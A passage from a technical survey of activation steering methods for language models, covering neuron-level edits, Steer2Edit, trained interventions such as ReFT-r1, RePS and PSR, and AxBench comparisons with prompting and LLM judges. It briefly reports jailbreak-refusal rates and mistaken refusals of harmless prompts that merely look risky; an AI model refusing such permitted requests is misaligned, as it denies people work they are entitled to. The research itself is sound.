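These are very strong edits. The added vector started at 1.25 times the typical length of the activation and was shortened in steps, down to half that length, if the reply was incoherent. Judging by the number of retries, at least 38% of the vectors produced incoherent text at full strength. Grouping the runs differently on the computer also changed about a third of replies under strong steering, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun. Random vectors of the same length might produce strange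 replies too, so a persona in this database is weak evidence that the neuron represents it.

### Fine-Grained Activation Steering

Picking neurons by description suits concepts that someone can name. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use contrasting examples to select units, and they change at most 100 numbers across the model. A unit is one number $x_i$ in the input to a weight matrix, together with the column of weights it multiplies. In a feed-forward layer's last matrix, this is a neuron and its output vector. But a unit isn't always a neuron, because the method also applies to attention, and the feed-forward units in the paper's opening experiment were the 4,096 numbers in the layer's output.

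The selection rule counts how consistently a unit separates good answers from bad ones. For each pair of examples, it checks whether $x_i$ is higher in the positive example or the negative one. If $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the shares of pairs that go each way, the unit's score is the larger of the two, and the method keeps the units with the highest scores. Counting makes layers comparable, since activations tend to grow with depth. Each selected unit then gets its own strength:

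$$x_i \leftarrow (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases}\alpha\, r_i^+ & \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^-,\\ -\alpha\, r_i^- & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A unit that is higher in the positive example of 90% of pairs gets $\gamma_i = 0.9\alpha$. Multiplying the activation makes the edit larger where the unit is already more active, but it can move negative activations in the wrong direction. For example, if a unit is at −1 in positive examples and −3 in negative ones, it counts as higher in the positive examples, so with $\alpha = 1$ the method doubles it from −1 to −2, closer to the negative examples.

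The method still did well on average. These are the mean accuracies on five sets of commonsense and maths questions:

| Model | Unsteered | Difference in means | Best earlier method | Fine-grained, attention | Fine-grained, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

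The better version beat the difference-in-means vector by nearly three points on each model, but which version was better depended on the model. On Gemma, more than half of the lead over the best earlier method came from one of the five datasets. Choosing units at random gave 79.1% there, so selection clearly matters. The particular rule matters less, since selecting by the size of the activation difference gave 83.1% and using one strength for all units gave 83.0%.

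Steering can also raise accuracy without improving control. In the opening experiment on yes-or-no questions, steering a single unit raised Llama 2's accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, more than steering the whole attention head did. In the example Feng and colleagues print, the unit worked by promoting "yes" and suppressing "no". Such a unit would raise the score of any model that answers "no" too often, without improving its understanding of the questions.

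Feng and colleagues did not compare the method with prompting or fine-tuning, or test whether steering for one task damages performance on others. A few large changes can do as much harm as many small ones, so changing fewer numbers is not necessarily less intrusive.

### Steer2Edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to edit, then change the weights permanently. They compute a difference-in-means vector $v$ for the output of each attention and feed-forward block, using the model's own replies with and without the behaviour. Every neuron and attention head gets a score,

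$$g_i = \cos(v,\, \bar o_i),$$

where $\bar o_i$ is the component's average output. A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative score means that it pushes away. The size of the edit is

$$|\lambda_i| = \frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\ 0)}{c},$$

so components with scores between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ stay as they are. The developer tunes $\tau$ and $c$ on validation data.

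For a neuron with a positive average activation, the edit simplifies to

$$w_n \leftarrow w_n + |\lambda_n|\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

An edited neuron adds some of the steering vector whenever it is active. If the neuron originally suppressed the behaviour, this addition partly cancels that effect. Edits to attention heads work the same way.

Suppose the steering vector is the formality direction (1, 0), with $\tau = 0.2$ and $c = 0.4$, and a neuron writes the business direction (0.6, 0.8) when the text is about business. The neuron's score is 0.6, so $|\lambda_n| = 1$ and its output vector becomes (1.6, 0.8). Business messages become more formal, while the birthday chat doesn't change because the neuron is inactive there. This is more selective than adding the vector everywhere, but the added formality appears only where the neuron already activates, so making birthday messages formal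 would require a different neuron.

Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on general tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. They also ran their own implementation of fine-grained steering on Llama 2 7B, which supplies the side-effect test missing from the original paper. General accuracy here is the average over maths, programming and commonsense questions:

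| Method | Jailbreaks refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Fine-grained steering, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Fine-grained steering, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit has the better trade-off, but it still reduced the model's general accuracy by about a fifth. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% while accuracy on school maths fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. The loss was much smaller on a newer Qwen model, where refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and general accuracy fell by less than a point. The edit also seems fairly well targeted, since Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts that merely look risky rose only from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering with about the same rate of mistaken refusals stopped 60.5% of jailbreaks, while Steer2Edit stopped 88.1% in that test.

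The truthfulness result is less convincing. The test checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and Steer2Edit raised Llama 3 8B's score from 40.3% to 53.1%. A variant without the sparsity rule raised it to 58.0% but left the model scoring 0% on all three general benchmarks. A higher score on this test therefore doesn't establish that a model has become more truthful.

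Shorter reasoning also came with a large loss of accuracy on hard questions, despite the claim that accuracy stays comparable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.4%, while a variant of the edit that allowed longer reasoning scored 67.5%.

The most effective edits for safety and truthfulness were mainly to a few attention heads, while shortening reasoning required changing feed-forward neurons across many layers. A search limited to single neurons could therefore miss the components that matter most for refusal.

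Sun and colleagues did not test prompting. Their trained baselines were full fine-tuning and the smallest version of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, both on small sets of examples. They also note that each method in their fine-grained comparison chose its own components, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from editing weights and how much from choosing better parts to edit. Steering the activations of the same heads and neurons that Steer2Edit selects would test this. A permanent edit runs on standard software and adds no computation per reply, but the developer can no longer adjust the strength from one reply to the next.

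## Training the intervention on examples of the wanted output

Almost all the methods described so far compute an edit from activations, and the researcher only finds out afterwards what the edited model writes. A trained intervention instead starts from examples of the wanted output. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in the edit until the model is likely to produce that output, while the model's weights stay fixed. The best interventions of this kind steer better than averaged vectors, but they are harder to explain.

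### Why a good detector can steer badly

A linear probe is a direction $w$ trained only to separate examples, so that $h \cdot w$ is high on tokens from texts with the concept and low on tokens from texts without it. Training does not use the layers after $h$, so deleting them would not change $w$.

Suppose the worked example has a third dimension that records whether a text has a postal address at the top, and that no later layer uses this dimension. Its value is 5 for every formal letter and 0 for every chat. Because it separates the two groups perfectly, a probe will rely on it heavily. The difference-in-means vector becomes (3.2, 1.6, 5), with two-thirds of its squared length in a dimension that has no effect on the output.

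A similar gap appeared in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where difference-in-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts but fell well short of prompting at steering. The training data may have contributed, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the steered model wrote the negative ones in reply to other instructions. A direction that separates these groups could partly encode GPT-4o mini's writing style.

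### The supervised steering vector

The simplest trained intervention has the same form as a difference-in-means vector. It adds one vector $w$ to the activation at every token, but gradient descent chooses $w$ to make the wanted replies probable:

$$\min_w\; -\sum_{t} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + w\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the wanted reply. Each training step runs the model on the prompt and reply with $w$ added, and computes a loss that is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability. It then backpropagates this loss through the later layers to find a small change in $w$ that reduces it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss but changes the weights. Wu and colleagues trained each vector on 72 replies that contained the concept.

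Suppose the wanted reply to the birthday chat opens with "Dear" instead of "Hi", and later says "party" instead of "meeting". The unsteered model gives "Dear" a probability of 10% and "party" 90%. If the formality reading sets the log-odds of "Dear" and the business reading sets those of "meeting", the first training step moves $w$ in the direction

$$0.9 \times (1,\ 0) - 0.1 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.84,\ -0.08).$$

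Each term is a direction that the later layers use, multiplied by the probability of the wrong word. This step raises formality by 0.84 and business by 0.44, whereas the original difference-in-means vector raises both equally. The correction for business is small at first because "meeting" is unlikely, and it grows if steering makes "meeting" more likely. The postal-address dimension gets no gradient because the later layers don't use it.

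Training could keep business out of the vector without anyone noticing the problem, as long as the training set included a formal reply about something else, such as a birthday. If every wanted reply had been a business letter, training would have favored words like "meeting" and put business into the vector.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that gradient descent can find a vector from a single example. However, the vector may then reproduce that example instead of a general behaviour. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors on one sentence each, and each vector reproduced its sentence. Training on more examples makes the vector capture what they have in common, which can still include their writers' habits.

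The training objective also doesn't penalize side effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trains vectors with an extra penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the unsteered model. Averaging can't include such a penalty because it has no objective to add it to.

### One vector for detecting and steering

Rank-one representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, trains a single vector to detect a concept and to produce it. The detection value of a token is $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. During training, the edit adds the vector to every token with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ largest detection values in the text:

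$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w.$$

If $k$ is 2 and four tokens have detection values of 0, 4, 1 and 2, every token receives $3w$. The loss is the same as for a supervised steering vector, plus a penalty on the detection values outside the top $k$, here 0 and 1. The penalty pushes those values toward zero, so the vector responds to only a few tokens. After training, the developer stops scaling $w$ by the detection values and adds $\alpha w$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$, as with a difference-in-means vector.

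ReFT-r1 was the only interpretability method in the benchmark that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at steering, and it also detected concepts well. It learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them negative. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so a full set cost less than one cent.

That takes little enough compute to train a dictionary as large as an SAE's. The researchers start from a list of concepts and train a vector for each, so they know what each vector should represent before training it, whereas an SAE's directions have to be labeled after they are learned. But a dictionary made this way can only contain concepts already on the list, and Wu and colleagues took their list from the labels of SAE features.

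### Training on preferences between replies

Raising the probability of a wanted reply doesn't necessarily make it more likely than an unwanted one. Suppose steering raises the average log-probability per token of a formal reply from −2.0 to −1.5, and that of a casual reply from −1.2 to −0.9. The loss for a supervised steering vector falls substantially, although the casual reply is still more likely.

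*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares the two replies directly. Its objective, RePS, adapts SimPO, a method for fine-tuning models on preferences. Let $s_+(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of reply $y$ when the edit promotes the concept, and $s_-(y)$ the same average when the edit suppresses it. With $y^c$ for the reply that contains the concept, $y^0$ for the one that doesn't, and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, a simplified version of the loss is

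$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_+(y^c) - s_+(y^0)]\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_-(y^0) - s_-(y^c)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. In the example, the first gap has improved only from −0.8 to −0.6, so most of the work remains. The second term trains the same intervention to remove the concept when a developer reverses it. When Yang and colleagues tested the method, they gave it 72 pairs of replies per concept.

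RePS steered better than the ordinary language-modelling loss on all four sizes of Gemma model in the paper, and better than BiPO, an earlier preference-based objective. Prompting still worked better, though RePS narrowed the gap. When used to suppress a concept in the larger Gemma 3 models, the trained interventions withstood attacks that overrode a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept, since an attacker's text can't remove a vector.

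### The form of an edit and the way its numbers are found

A supervised steering vector, a ReFT-r1 vector and a difference-in-means vector change a running model in the same way but differ in how their numbers are found. Hewitt's companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026), uses "form" for the kind of edit, such as adding one fixed vector, and "estimator" for the procedure that sets the edit's numbers, such as averaging or gradient descent.

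The distinction affects how much a failed experiment proves. Tan and Braun found that difference-in-means vectors often push a model the wrong way. That is evidence against averaging, but there might be a better vector of the same form that averaging would never find. Hewitt cites the note and two earlier studies as evidence that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than averaged ones, preserve text quality, and are less prone to crosstalk, in which steering for one thing also triggers another.

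Whether a vector is trained or averaged doesn't fully explain how well it steers. Supervised steering vectors and ReFT-r1 vectors have the same form, and both are trained by gradient descent on a language-modelling loss, yet only ReFT-r1 was competitive in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. RePS improved on other gradient-trained vectors by changing only the objective. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains vectors that edit only the prompt's tokens, distinguishes methods more finely, by functional form, training objective, location and hyperparameters such as strength, any of which can decide a comparison.

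Many comparisons also change both the form of the intervention and how it is estimated. Yang and colleagues report that learned interventions tend to balance efficacy and side effects better than training-free methods. But several of their learned methods also use more flexible edits than a fixed vector, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of training. A fair test of a flexible edit would compare it with a fixed vector trained on the same replies with the same objective.

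### Edits that depend on the current activation

Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), from 2024, learns a small set of directions and a rule for resetting the activation along them:

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and $Rh$ gives the activation's current value along each. $Wh + b$ gives the new values. The edit replaces the current values with the new ones and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training determines $R$, $W$ and $b$.

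Two earlier edits are special cases of this one with a single direction. If $W$ is zero, the edit sets the value along that direction to $b$, which is clamping. If $b$ is also zero, it projects the direction out. A nonzero $W$ lets the new value depend on the context, so the edit could make a condolence letter and a birthday message formal in different ways.

This flexibility requires more trained parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, LoReFT with four directions has 18,436, compared with 2,304 for a steering vector. Wu and colleagues class it as a fine-tuning method, although it doesn't change the model's weights. LoReFT adds little computation at run time. *On representation steering* estimates that a rank-8 LoRA adaptor at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 0.003% to the computation, and a LoReFT edit of the same rank needs a similar number of operations.

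A more modest option keeps one direction and learns only how strongly to apply it. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) takes the difference-in-means direction $d_\ell$ at each layer and trains a gate:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + (g_\ell \cdot h_\ell + c_\ell)\, d_\ell.$$

This edit uses both estimators, averaging for the direction and gradient descent for the strength. In the worked example, a gate that computes 2 minus the current formality would add two units to the birthday chat and none to the letter of condolence. The gate has few trainable numbers and, according to the paper, needs little data. The developer also doesn't have to search by hand for a layer and a strength, since a gate can learn to stay near zero at layers where steering doesn't help. The researchers can limit how much the strength varies by adding a penalty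 that pulls the gate's outputs towards a fixed value.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains both the direction and the gate to imitate the effect of a prompt. An instruction to be formal, for example, changes the activations at every later token, but changes some more than others. The paper's analysis suggests that the size of this change can be predicted from the activation itself, so an edit could reproduce the change without the instruction. The resulting method, PSR, adds a learned direction at a strength that the gate computes for each token. The developer can still scale the whole edit up or down.

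The single-layer version of PSR can match prompting exactly only if the instruction has no further influence after the edited layer. This condition is hard to meet because later layers can still attend to the instruction. The all-layer version avoids this condition by making a smaller edit at every layer.

### Generating the edit from a written request

All these methods need a new round of training for each concept. *HyperSteer* (2025) instead trains a second network once to produce a steering vector for any request in words, such as "write formally". This network reads the request, and a small final part converts its last activation into a vector for the main model. Training uses the language-modelling loss on data from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Gradients pass through the main model, but only the second network's weights are updated.

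In the most successful version, the second network also takes the main model's activations on the user's prompt as input. The request for formality can then produce different vectors for a question about a birthday and a question about tax. As the number of different requests in the training set grew, training took less computation to reach a similar loss on familiar requests paired with new prompts.

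*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the single addition with several small ones. Its method, FLAS, trains a network $f$ that takes the current activation and the concept $c$ and returns a direction to move in. It applies this network $K$ times:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \frac{T}{K}\, f\big(h^{(k)}, c\big).$$

$T$ sets how far the activation moves in total. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a later step can correct an earlier one. On the birthday chat, a first step of (2, 0) would raise formality by 2 and business by 1.2. A second step of (0, −1.5) would cancel the rise in business. The two steps add up to (2, −1.5), the solution to the worked example.

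The paper reports that FLAS is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, including on concepts left out of its training, using the same value of $T$ for every concept. FLAS learned curved paths that differed from token to token, which the paper takes as a sign that the usual picture of steering, with the same straight push for every token, is incomplete. That may be right, but a flexible network can learn a curved path even when a straight one would work, so the shape of the paths is weak evidence about how the main model represents concepts.

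### What a trained vector leaves unexplained

A developer knows which examples went into a difference-in-means vector and can read the texts that activate an SAE feature. With a trained vector, the developer knows the training objective, but this shows only that adding the vector made certain replies more likely. Training on formal replies might produce a vector for formality, but it might also produce one that makes the model write as if to a government office, or imitate the LLM that wrote the examples. If all three make the training replies equally likely, the developer can't tell from the loss which one training produced.

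Training may not produce a unique vector. In the three-dimensional example, training never changes the third number, so two runs with different starting values would produce vectors that point in different directions but have identical effects. Later layers in a real model probably respond only weakly to many directions, which would produce a milder version of this problem. A low cosine similarity between a trained vector and a known feature is therefore poor evidence that the two work differently.

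Hewitt sees no reason to call averaged vectors or SAE features more natural than trained ones. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and the "formality" vector that turned out to be half about business supports this view. But averaging allows fewer surprises, because the choice of examples and layer determines the vector, whereas gradient descent can search for any combination of numbers that works. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers the model toward a different task at each of four strengths, so a label that is correct at one strength can be wrong at another.

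Some trained methods do give developers something to inspect. A ReFT-r1 vector is trained jointly to detect and to steer, so a developer can look up the texts it detects. A PSR gate shows which tokens are steered most strongly. According to *Steer Like the LLM*, the single-layer version of PSR helps show how a model represents the attribute at that layer, while the all-layer version shows more about how the earlier layers built up that representation.

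Methods that start from a written request are harder to inspect because another trained network determines how the activations change. The request shows only what the developer asked for. When the network also takes the user's prompt as input, each prompt gets its own vector, so there is no single vector to study.

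## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who can edit a model's activations can also prompt it, so steering is useful only if it does something that prompting does not. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts, and prompting clearly performed best. Some trained interventions have since outperformed it on the benchmark's own metric, but difference-in-means vectors and single SAE features still score far below prompting.

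### How AxBench scores a reply

In each test, a model has to answer an ordinary instruction while including an unrelated concept. Some concepts are topics, such as "terms related to apple trees", and some are rules, such as including a telephone number. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. They drew 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote a short prompt for each concept telling the model to include it.

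GPT-4o mini also judges the replies. It gives each one 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The reply's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

or zero if any of them is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A fluent reply that is full of apple trees but ignores the question has scores of 2, 0 and 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, but the harmonic mean gives it nothing. The same goes for a perfect answer that never mentions apple trees.

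The overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, the share of a method's replies that scored above zero can't exceed its average score. An average of 0.2 therefore means that 80% or more of the replies got a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

Every steering method also needs a strength. Wu and colleagues tuned it separately for each concept, using the scores on five instructions, and tested the result on five others. They did not tune the prompts this way.

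### The original ranking

These are the averages over the four sets of concepts:

| Method | What it changes | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, with a trained low-rank edit | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, with a small trained addition | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, with one averaged vector | 0.239 |
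| SAE feature | Activations, with one feature's direction | 0.165 |

With the SAE features, more than four replies in five scored zero. Difference-in-means vectors did better on average, but their win rate against the SAE features was only 58.7% in the benchmark's table, where 50% would be a tie. ReFT-r1's was 81.8%. (The paper's text instead gives 61.6% and 88.0%.) The comparison between difference-in-means vectors and SAE features is therefore mostly between two methods that usually failed.

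Prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On one of the two sets of concepts for Gemma 2 2B, prompting and LoReFT scored about the same (0.698 and 0.701), but on a set for the 9B model, prompting scored 1.075 and LoReFT 0.777. One would expect this if prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, and it suggests that results from very small models overstate how well steering compares with prompting.

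Wu and colleagues also checked whether they had used the wrong features. For each concept, they searched the SAE for the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, and steered with that feature instead of the one whose label had supplied the concept. The average detection score (the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. Many of the original features were therefore poor detectors of the concepts in their own labels, but replacing them with good detectors didn't improve steering. Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that change the output would explain this, since the best detector need not be a feature that changes the output.

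### Whether the test was fair to sparse autoencoders

AxBench's choice of concepts helps the SAE in one way, because every concept is the label of an existing SAE feature. A developer who wants to control a particular behaviour, such as formality, may find no feature for it, and AxBench doesn't test this case.

The SAE also scores lower because some labels are wrong or describe only part of what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature labelled "terms related to apple trees" promotes words about harvests. A prompt contains the label, so the model can follow it exactly, and ReFT-r1 and LoRA train on replies written to fit the label. The SAE feature still promotes words about harvests, and the judge marks it down for missing the apple trees. Searching for features that better detect each concept should have fixed some of these mismatches, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation, but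 that search could only replace the feature, not the concept.

Prompting belongs in the comparison, though some researchers also object to it as a baseline because companies train chat models specifically to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting performs better, but a developer choosing between the methods benefits from it without any extra work. If anything, the baseline was weak, because nobody revised the prompts that failed.

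### Labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels and badly chosen features. They replaced the labels, which a language model had written, with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. One such tag is "baseball". They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest.

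They say that a feature flags a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. To measure how well the flags match a tag, they use a version of the F1 score:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of untagged posts it flags. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant the researchers set to 0.001. In the ordinary F1 score, $c = 1$. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so one wrongly flagged post counts as much as about ten missed ones.

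Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball". One feature flags 90 of them and 40 other posts, perhaps because it responds to sport in general. Another flags only 60 of them but just 5 other posts. The ordinary F1 score is higher for the broad feature (0.78 versus 0.73), while the adjusted score is higher for the narrow one (0.57 versus 0.30). The narrow feature is probably better for steering, because a developer who wants text about baseball doesn't want text about other sports. In a later run, however, the ordinary score also seemed to work well, so the adjustment may not matter much.

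Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, which measure whether turning a feature up promotes its own words. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and tried 20 strengths for each pair on 20 instructions. According to Wu and colleagues' paper, AxBench also chose a separate strength for each feature, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used a single strength for all features and present their own approach as an improvement. The real difference is the number of replies used to judge each strength, which was five for Wu and colleagues and 15 in each round of cross-validation for Jørgensen and Hansen. With five replies, chance can easily make a poor strength look best.

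On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench, but still below prompting. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as those Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement comes from the selection and the labels, not from another difference in the set-up.

### What the rebuttal establishes

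The tie with LoRA is weak evidence because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and nobody trained a LoRA adaptor on the new tags, such as "baseball". The researchers did rerun prompting on these tags, and it also scored higher than it had on the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because short, common labels are easier for the model to understand. LoRA would probably have gained for the same reason. Prompting is the only one of the two methods that was tested on the same tags as the SAE features, and it scored higher than they did. The paper's full title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the paper doesn't report results for a difference-in-means vector on these tags either.

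LoRA was also a weak baseline, so a method that matches it has not matched the best fine-tuning. On one set of concepts for Gemma 2 9B, LoRA scored 0.602, well below LoReFT's 0.777 and even below its own 0.641 on the smaller model.

Jørgensen and Hansen's more convincing result is that the features they selected steered better than random features when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing good features, not from renaming them. This held even without the output score, which made only a modest difference. So a feature that cleanly matches a human tag has a good chance of producing that topic, and the sparsity of the SAE didn't seem to affect this much.

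When the researchers looked only at the concept rating, the gap between features and prompts mostly closed, so the rest of prompting's lead must come from fluency and relevance. In one of their examples, a model with a China feature turned up answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the reply 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products than for research.

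The average doesn't reflect some of the method's limits. It keeps at most 50 pairs per forum from an SAE with about 131,000 features, and these tend to be common topics. Like Arad and colleagues' filter, it finds features that steer well but doesn't make the rest of the SAE's features usable. The researchers tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and it also worked at layer 17, which they hadn't used for tuning. But they didn't manage to steer another model, Llama 3.1 8B, well with a public set of SAEs for it.

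Steering also scores below prompting when features are filtered by output score alone. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists Arad and colleagues' result for Gemma 2 9B as 0.546, about half of prompting's 1.075.

### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on GPT-4o mini's ratings. Three studies compared an LLM judge's ratings of steered text with people's ratings:

| Study | What people rated | Agreement with the judge |
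|---|---|---|
| *MetaSteer* (2026) | 50 replies, one rater | Intraclass correlation of 0.70 |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) | Concept only, 432 replies | Correlation of 0.87 |
| *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) | Concept, relevance and fluency, 1,200 texts | Adequate for concept and fluency, weaker for relevance |

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the correlation was 0.95 for the most specific concepts and 0.83 for the broadest. A judge can tell more easily whether a reply mentions apple trees than whether it is formal, so AxBench's ratings may be more reliable than ratings of the behaviours that developers usually want to steer.

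Random errors have little effect on the averages here, because each method has five test replies for each of 500 concepts and mistakes in both directions largely cancel. In tests of a different steering method, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* used judges from two companies on the same 7,200 comparisons, each with three possible verdicts: the steered reply, the unsteered reply or a tie. The judges agreed on only 59% of individual verdicts, but their results for the main method were almost the same, with improvements of 15.25% and 15.42%. Their overall results disagreed for only one of the four kinds of steering vector, the one taken from a probe.

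Scores from two papers that used different LLM judges are hard to compare, even if both tests are called AxBench. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studies LLM judges in general, found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while two different judges agreed 76% of the time.

A consistent bias is a bigger danger, because averaging over more replies doesn't remove it. In the test with 1,200 texts, people gave 176 of them a 1 for relevance where the judge gave a 2. The judge was similarly lenient in one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples. The instruction was to suggest names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature turned up, the model suggested "Jurassic Jigs" and "Fossil Hunters", and the judge gave the reply full marks for relevance and 1.5 overall. Steering makes replies go off topic more often than prompting does, so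 a stricter judge would probably widen prompting's lead.

The judge sometimes scores the concept too low, which has the opposite effect. Steered with a feature for ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this answer 0 for the concept, and a 2 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1.2.

Jørgensen and Hansen print four more cases as failures of the benchmark, but three of them would not affect the ranking because the overall score would have been zero anyway. In one, a feature for training made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy". The judge missed the concept, but it also gave the reply 0 for fluency. In another, a feature for Spain produced a program with Spanish comments, and the judge again missed the concept but also gave 0 for relevance. The exception is a cavalry feature that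 made the model write about a horse. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than GPT-4o mini on some ratings, but the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

*MetaSteer* points out that steering research often uses the same model to generate texts and to grade them. This is also a concern in AxBench, where GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts and training replies and also rated the outputs. If it gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own, this would raise the scores of ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA, which learn to reproduce its replies, but not those of SAE features. None of the human checks was designed to measure this bias. It seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.165 to 0.543, but it could matter when scores are closer.

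### Trained interventions catch up with prompting

Several trained methods now match or beat prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* collects scores for many of them on one set of 500 concepts for each model:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
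| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| One fixed vector per layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR at every layer, trained the same way | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer's lead of 0.01 to 0.02 is small enough to be noise, but PSR's gain on the smaller model is too large for that. PSR's gain comes entirely from a higher rating for the concept, and its replies were noticeably less relevant than prompted ones. The harmonic mean is higher despite the lost relevance, but a developer who needs relevant answers might still prefer prompting. Yang and colleagues also found that no steering method beat prompting once they counted a wider range of side effects.

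More surprisingly, the fixed vectors perform about as well as prompting, even though they use the same addition as a difference-in-means vector, at every layer instead of one. This supports Hewitt's point that poor results from a difference-in-means vector are not evidence against adding vectors in general, although steering at every layer may account for part of the gain. On the 9B model, a fixed vector trained to imitate a prompt and added at a single layer scored 0.903, almost three times the difference-in-means vector's score. The same procedure scored only 0.311 on the 2B model, so results from one model may not hold for another.

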